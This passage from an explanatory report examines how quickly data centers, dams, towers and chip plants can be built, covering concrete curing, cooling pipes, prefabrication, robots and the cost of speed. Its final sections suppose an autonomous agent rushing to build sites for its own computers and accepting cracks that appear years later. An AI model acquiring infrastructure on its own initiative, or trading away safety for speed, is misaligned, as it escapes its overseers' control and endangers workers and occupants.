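A large site can also start operating before it is finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would open its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation by September 2027. Someone who needed only part of its computing power could therefore start 18 months before the site was complete. At Colossus, Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the first 100,000 GPUs were running by 11 August 2024, three weeks before Musk's announcement.

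### Robots that install equipment

Installation robots have made the most progress on solar farms, where they repeat one movement thousands of times. The US company Terabase used an automated field factory to install 17 megawatts of panels at an Arizona solar farm in 2023. In 2024, the power company AES introduced a panel-lifting robot called Maximo. AES said the robot could halve the time it takes to mount panels, which is only part of building a solar farm.

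A 100-megawatt solar farm has roughly 180,000 panels. A robot that mounted one a minute, day and night, would take 125 days, and ten robots would take less than two weeks. But somebody first has to drive the steel posts into the ground and attach the frames, and electricians have to wire and test the panels afterwards.

Companies have published few comparable timings for robots that install servers. The work is awkward for a robot because it involves handling both very heavy loads and fine cables and hoses. The IEA notes that a single AI server rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. Standard racks with simple connectors should make the job easier for robots as well as people.

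Robots would have saved little time at Colossus once the racks began to arrive. The project took 122 days, and only 19 of them fell between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Some of those 19 days probably went into tests. If robots had done all the work in that period instantly, the project would have taken 103 days, making it about 1.2 times as fast. Saving more time would have required shortening the 103 days spent preparing the building, power and cooling.

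## Construction

xAI probably saved more than a year at Colossus by starting with an existing building. Concrete has to harden while a new building goes up, but most of the wait has other causes.

### The order of work

Builders work mostly from the bottom up. They prepare the ground, pour the foundation, put up the frame, install services such as pipes, cables and ventilation, and then finish the walls, floors and ceilings. The foundation comes before the frame because it has to carry the frame's weight. Services come before finishes because the finishes cover them. A plasterer who closes a wall before the electrician has wired it will have to open it again. Finishing also has to wait for the roof and windows, because rain ruins plasterboard.

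Preparing the ground can take years. At Hoover Dam, workers dug tunnels to carry the Colorado River around the site and then scraped the riverbed down to bedrock. They worked for more than two years before pouring the dam's first concrete, according to Invention & Technology's *Desert Colossus*. Meanwhile, other teams built the penstocks, the huge pipes that feed the turbines.

Trades must work in a set order on each part of a building, but different trades can work on different floors at the same time. Suppose a 40-storey tower needs five trades, and each takes a week per floor. If each trade finished the whole tower before the next one started, the work would take 200 weeks. If each trade follows one floor behind the last, it takes 44 weeks. The builders of the Empire State Building worked this way and finished its 102 storeys in 410 days, in 1930 and 1931. With enough workers to do each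 job in half a week, the tower would take 22 weeks, as long as the crews didn't get in each other's way and each new floor hardened quickly enough to carry the next.

### How long concrete takes to harden

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, not because it dries. The reaction starts fast and then slows. Engineers often estimate concrete's strength after *t* days, as a fraction of its 28-day strength, with the formula *t*/(*a* + *bt*). The constants *a* and *b* depend on the cement and on how workers treat the concrete as it hardens. For concrete made with ordinary cement and kept moist, *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.85.

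| Cement and treatment | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, kept moist | 21% | 46% | 70% | 88% |
| Rapid-hardening, kept moist | 31% | 59% | 80% | 92% |
| Ordinary, heated with steam | 51% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
| Rapid-hardening, heated with steam | 60% | 82% | 93% | 97% |

The 28 days in building specifications refer to when concrete is tested, not to a compulsory wait. Workers fill small moulds from the batch they are pouring. A laboratory keeps these samples moist at a fixed temperature and crushes them after 28 days to check that the supplier delivered the strength the design requires. The date is a convention, and ForConstructionPros' *How to plan and manage curing for mass concrete pours* recommends testing slow-hardening mixes after 42 or 56 days instead.

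Builders keep working during the four weeks before a concrete sample is tested for its 28-day strength. If they can remove a floor's supports once it reaches 70% of that strength, they wait seven days with ordinary concrete, four and a half with rapid-hardening cement, and two with ordinary cement and steam. They can pour the next floor sooner if they leave props under the new one to pass its load down to older, stronger floors. But the sample may then fail at four weeks, when several more floors already rest on the weak one. Temperature sensors in the concrete reduce this risk, because engineers can estimate its strength from how warm it has been and for how long.

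Some fast-setting cements can carry traffic within a few hours, so road crews use them for overnight repairs. They cost more than ordinary cement, and workers have little time to place them.

Using precast concrete parts keeps hardening time from delaying a project, because a factory casts the beams, stairs and wall panels while other workers are still digging the foundation. Many factories heat the moulds overnight, lift out a part each morning and cast the next one the same day.

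### Why thick concrete can take years to cool

The reaction that hardens concrete gives off heat. In a thick block, the middle stays hot while the surface cools and shrinks, and the difference can crack the concrete. Gajda and VanGeem (2002) report that specifications usually limit the concrete's temperature to 57 °C and the difference between its centre and surface to 19 °C. According to *Mass Concrete Structures*, unstable compounds form in some concretes above about 71 °C, and these can expand and crack the structure months or years after construction.

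Heat leaves a solid in a time of order *L*²/*α*, where *L* is the distance from the middle to the nearest surface and *α* is the *thermal diffusivity*, which measures how readily a material changes temperature. WBDG's *CRD-C37-73 Method of Test for Thermal Diffusivity of Mass Concrete* defines thermal diffusivity as conductivity divided by heat capacity per unit volume. The diffusivity of concrete is about one millionth of a square metre per second.

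For a distance of 0.3 metres, the formula gives 0.09 divided by 0.000001, which is 90,000 seconds, or about a day. For 3 metres it gives over three months, and for 30 metres nearly 30 years. The time grows with the square of the distance because a wall twice as thick holds twice as much heat per square metre of surface and loses it half as fast, since the temperature falls more gradually towards the surface.

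The table compares the formula's results, where *L* is half the thickness of a wall, with cooling times from the American Concrete Institute's *Report on Thermal and Volume Change Effects on Cracking of Mass Concrete* (2007).

| Thickness of the wall | *L*²/*α* | Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 metres | 1.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 1.5 metres | 6.5 days | 1 week |
| 15 metres | 1.8 years | 2 years |
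| 152 metres | 183 years | About 200 years |

An ordinary wall or floor therefore cools within hours or days, and only very thick concrete takes months or years. *Mass Concrete for Buildings and Bridges* (Gajda, 2007) explains that engineers used to associate heat buildup with dams, but that fast-track schedules and cement-rich mixes now make it a problem in typical buildings and bridges. A mix that saves several days on a thin floor could require weeks of temperature control in a thick foundation.

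### How the builders of Hoover Dam avoided a 125-year wait

Hoover Dam is 660 feet (201 metres) thick at the base and 45 feet at the crest, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hoover Dam*. By the formula, the crest would take about a year and a half to cool and the base more than 300 years. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency responsible for the dam, calculated at the time that concrete poured in one go would take 125 years to cool to the temperature of its surroundings. The agency's *Concrete* adds that the stresses would have made the dam crack and crumble.

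The builders instead divided the dam into columns about 25 to 60 feet across and raised each one in layers five feet deep. No column could rise more than five feet in 72 hours, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so each layer could lose some heat before the next covered it. Workers also laid thin steel pipes in the concrete and pumped river water through them, followed by chilled water from a refrigeration plant that could make 1,000 tons of ice a day. As the columns cooled, they shrank, and workers forced grout, a mixture of cement and water, into the gaps between them to join them into one solid mass.

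The pipes probably sped up the cooling more than the columns did. By the formula, a 60-foot column would still take more than two and a half years to cool through its sides. The builders put 582 miles of pipe into 3.25 million cubic yards of concrete, or a metre of pipe for every 2.7 cubic metres. If they spaced the pipes evenly, neighbouring pipes were about 1.6 metres apart. Taking *L* as half that distance gives a cooling time of about a week. Several weeks is more realistic, because heat drains into a thin pipe more slowly than through a whole exposed face.

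Heat still affected the schedule. At five feet every three days, a column of the dam's full height, 726 feet, takes at least 435 days to pour, or 60% of the 722 days between the first concrete in June 1933 and the last in May 1935. Workers also left an eight-foot slot open in the middle of the dam to reach the cooling pipes. They filled it only after the cooling finished in mid-March 1935, according to Rogers's *Hoover Dam*. The project took five years, two fewer than the contract allowed.

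Engineers had also considered removing the heat by blowing cold air through slots in the dam, chilling the sand and gravel before mixing, or building with precast blocks, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Cooling of Concrete Dams* (1949). The 125-year limit applied only to a single uncooled pour, so an engineer who treated it as the minimum time for building the dam would have overestimated it by more than a century.

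A building on wet clay sinks as its weight squeezes out the water, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance the water has to travel. A layer of soft clay ten metres thick can take 20 years to settle. Builders can shorten the water's path by pushing drains into the clay every metre and a half before construction, then piling earth on top to squeeze the water out. The water escapes sideways into the drains, and most of the settling is over in about a year.

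### How fast similar structures can go up

A house takes much longer to build than the work itself requires. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) gives a modern estimate of 86.5 hours of labour per 100 square feet, or about 2,160 hours for a house of 2,500 square feet. American builders typically take around eight months, or about 1,340 working hours, so on average fewer than two people are working on the house at any time during the working day. Probably nobody is working on it for much of that time, while the builder waits for the next crew or delivery.

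In 1983, two teams of several hundred workers in San Diego raced to see how fast they could each build a house. They used quick-setting concrete for the floor, and the winners finished in two hours and 45 minutes. The builders had planned and rehearsed for months, and nobody would build ordinary houses this way. But the race suggests that the physical minimum time for building a small house is closer to hours than to months.

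In 2015, the Chinese company Broad Sustainable Building put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, or three storeys a day. An ordinary tower of that height takes two years or more. Broad had already spent four and a half months making the tower's 2,736 modules in a factory, so a customer ordering the same tower from scratch would have waited at least five months, plus the time for design and foundations. Prefabrication shortened the time on site much more than the time from order to completion, although five months is still only about a fifth of two years.

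Huoshenshan Hospital in Wuhan, which had 1,000 beds for Covid-19 patients, was built in about ten days in early 2020. Thousands of workers, working day and night in shifts, assembled it from prefabricated rooms on a concrete base. The design drew on a hospital that Beijing had built in a week during the SARS epidemic of 2003. Permanent hospitals of this size usually take years, but they aren't really comparable, because Huoshenshan had only one or two storeys and closed after about two months.

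Despite these cases, prefabrication's share of new US homes has fallen from about a third at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s to 5% now, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated*. Potter explains that a factory has to divide a building into pieces small enough to ship, strengthen them for the journey and add connectors to join them on site. Long-distance transport is also expensive, so each factory typically serves customers within about a day's drive and can't make enough identical parts to become very efficient. These objections are about cost, so prefabrication can be worthwhile for a buyer who cares mainly about the completion date, even if it saves no money.

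Chip plants are useful for comparing countries because they need similar buildings and machines everywhere. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production at 635 plants on new sites, excluding any permitting before work began. Between 2010 and 2020, the average was 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States. The US average in the 1990s was 665 days. Newer plants are more complex, and the 918-day average covers only 22 projects. But physical processes such as the hardening of concrete take no longer in the United States than in Taiwan, so they can hardly explain the nine-month gap between the two.

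The gap hasn't closed since. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that a US plant also takes twice as long to build as one in Taiwan. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. That took about three and a half years, including a one-year delay according to TrendForce, a market-research firm. In Kumamoto, Japan, where crews worked around the clock, TSMC and its partners needed about 32 months. Both projects took longer than VerWey's averages, so even an experienced company with plenty of money can't count on building as fast abroad as it does at home.

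### Robots on building sites

Contractors already use robots that print floor plans onto concrete, tie reinforcing steel, smooth plasterboard and drive steel posts for solar farms. Most published speeds come from the manufacturers. Built Robotics, for example, says two people can install up to 300 posts a day with its pile-driving machine. At that rate, one machine would take about ten weeks to install the posts for a solar farm with 20,000 of them.

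Autonomous excavators have had more careful tests. In 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Science Robotics* that their excavator moved about as much material per hour as an experienced operator and could work for more than 24 hours without help. The gain came from the longer hours. At Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers, with a few people supervising from a control room. But human crews can also work around the clock, as they did when pouring concrete at Hoover Dam in the 1930s, so driverless machines on such a site save more labour than time.

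A single type of robot can shorten a construction project only slightly. Suppose an office building takes 18 months with one shift a day: two months of excavation, 14 months of other work, and two months of hardening and testing that nobody can shorten. A robotic excavator that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 would finish in two weeks, reducing the project to 16.5 months. If robots could also do all the other work around the clock, the project would take just under six months. That would require robots for dozens of trades, and they would have to work in half-finished rooms that change from day to day.

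### The long record of flat productivity

Past machines have helped construction less than expected. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added (the value of the industry's output minus what it buys from other industries) per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Labour productivity in manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Goldman Sachs' *Productivity stagnation in construction industry* reports that construction productivity fell less, by 30% between 1970 and 2024.

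Some of the decline may come from the way statisticians adjust for prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson replaced the price index for construction with the one for the whole economy, construction nearly kept pace with everything else. So they also counted houses, which doesn't require a price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes a year per worker in the first five years of the data, which start in 1990, and 2.35 in the last five. Homes had become larger, so the floor area per worker grew, but only by about 0.5% a year. These figures make a 40% fall doubtful and a large improvement very unlikely.

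The industry's capital per worker grew slightly faster than in the economy as a whole, so a shortage of equipment doesn't explain its record. Potter gives several reasons why better tools achieved so little. Every site has its own shape, soil and weather, and even in the largest US market, single-family homes, builders produce only about a million units a year, compared with 15 million cars. Each building also involves many subcontractors, who coordinate little and often work from drawings that don't fully define it. They fill the gaps with experience and informal standards, so a new method requires extra design work and training, and a mistake can send the project far over budget.

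An agent could probably help with drawings and coordination. It could work out the position of every pipe and cable before anyone starts, find where they cross, and give each subcontractor a new plan within minutes when a delivery is late. This would not make a bricklayer faster, but it would shorten the time a site stands empty. On a house with fewer than two people at work, that may save more time than faster bricklaying would.

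Productivity also measures output per hour of labour, whereas an agent trying to build quickly would care more about calendar time. The Empire State Building took only 410 days at 1930 productivity because more than 3,000 people worked on it at once. Flat productivity is therefore good evidence that cheap, general improvements in construction are hard to find, but weaker evidence about how fast a customer able and willing to pay for speed could build a single plant.

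### What faster building costs

The cheapest way to build faster is to work more hours per week, but even that is expensive with human workers. Suppose a crew goes from 40 to 60 hours a week and earns time and a half for the extra 20, so the employer pays 70 hours' regular wages. If tired workers get 10% less done per hour, the crew does 54 hours' worth of work. The job takes 26% less time, and its labour cost rises by 30%. Potter estimates that labour makes up about half the cost of building a house, so the house would cost about 15% more.

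Few people would pay that to move into a house some weeks earlier, but the owner of a chip plant might. At an interest rate of 8%, a finished $20 billion plant costs its owner about $4.4 million for every day it stands idle. An agent that expected a similar return from a factory or data centre would have the same reason to pay for night shifts, spare cranes and air freight.

Building faster can also harm workers' health. Hoover Dam employed 3,500 people on average and 5,218 at the peak, in three shifts a day. Work began before there was enough housing and drinking water, and Rogers reports that heat exhaustion killed 14 workers in the summer of 1931, when temperatures at the site reached 49 °C. The official death toll for the whole project was 96, which leaves out people who quit or lost their jobs before they died. Robots could do some of the most dangerous work, though working near fast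 machines is also dangerous.

The cost of defects is harder to estimate because they may take years to appear. A thick foundation that overheats can pass its 28-day strength test and start to crack long after the builders have left. When construction speeds up, inspectors also have less time to check each pipe before the wall is closed, and a leak that would take an hour to repair in an open wall can take days once the rooms are finished. How much these defects matter depends on how long the building has to last. A company that needs an office for 50 years should wait for the concrete to cool properly, but an agent that needs a building for its computers for only two years could accept cracks that appear in the tenth year.
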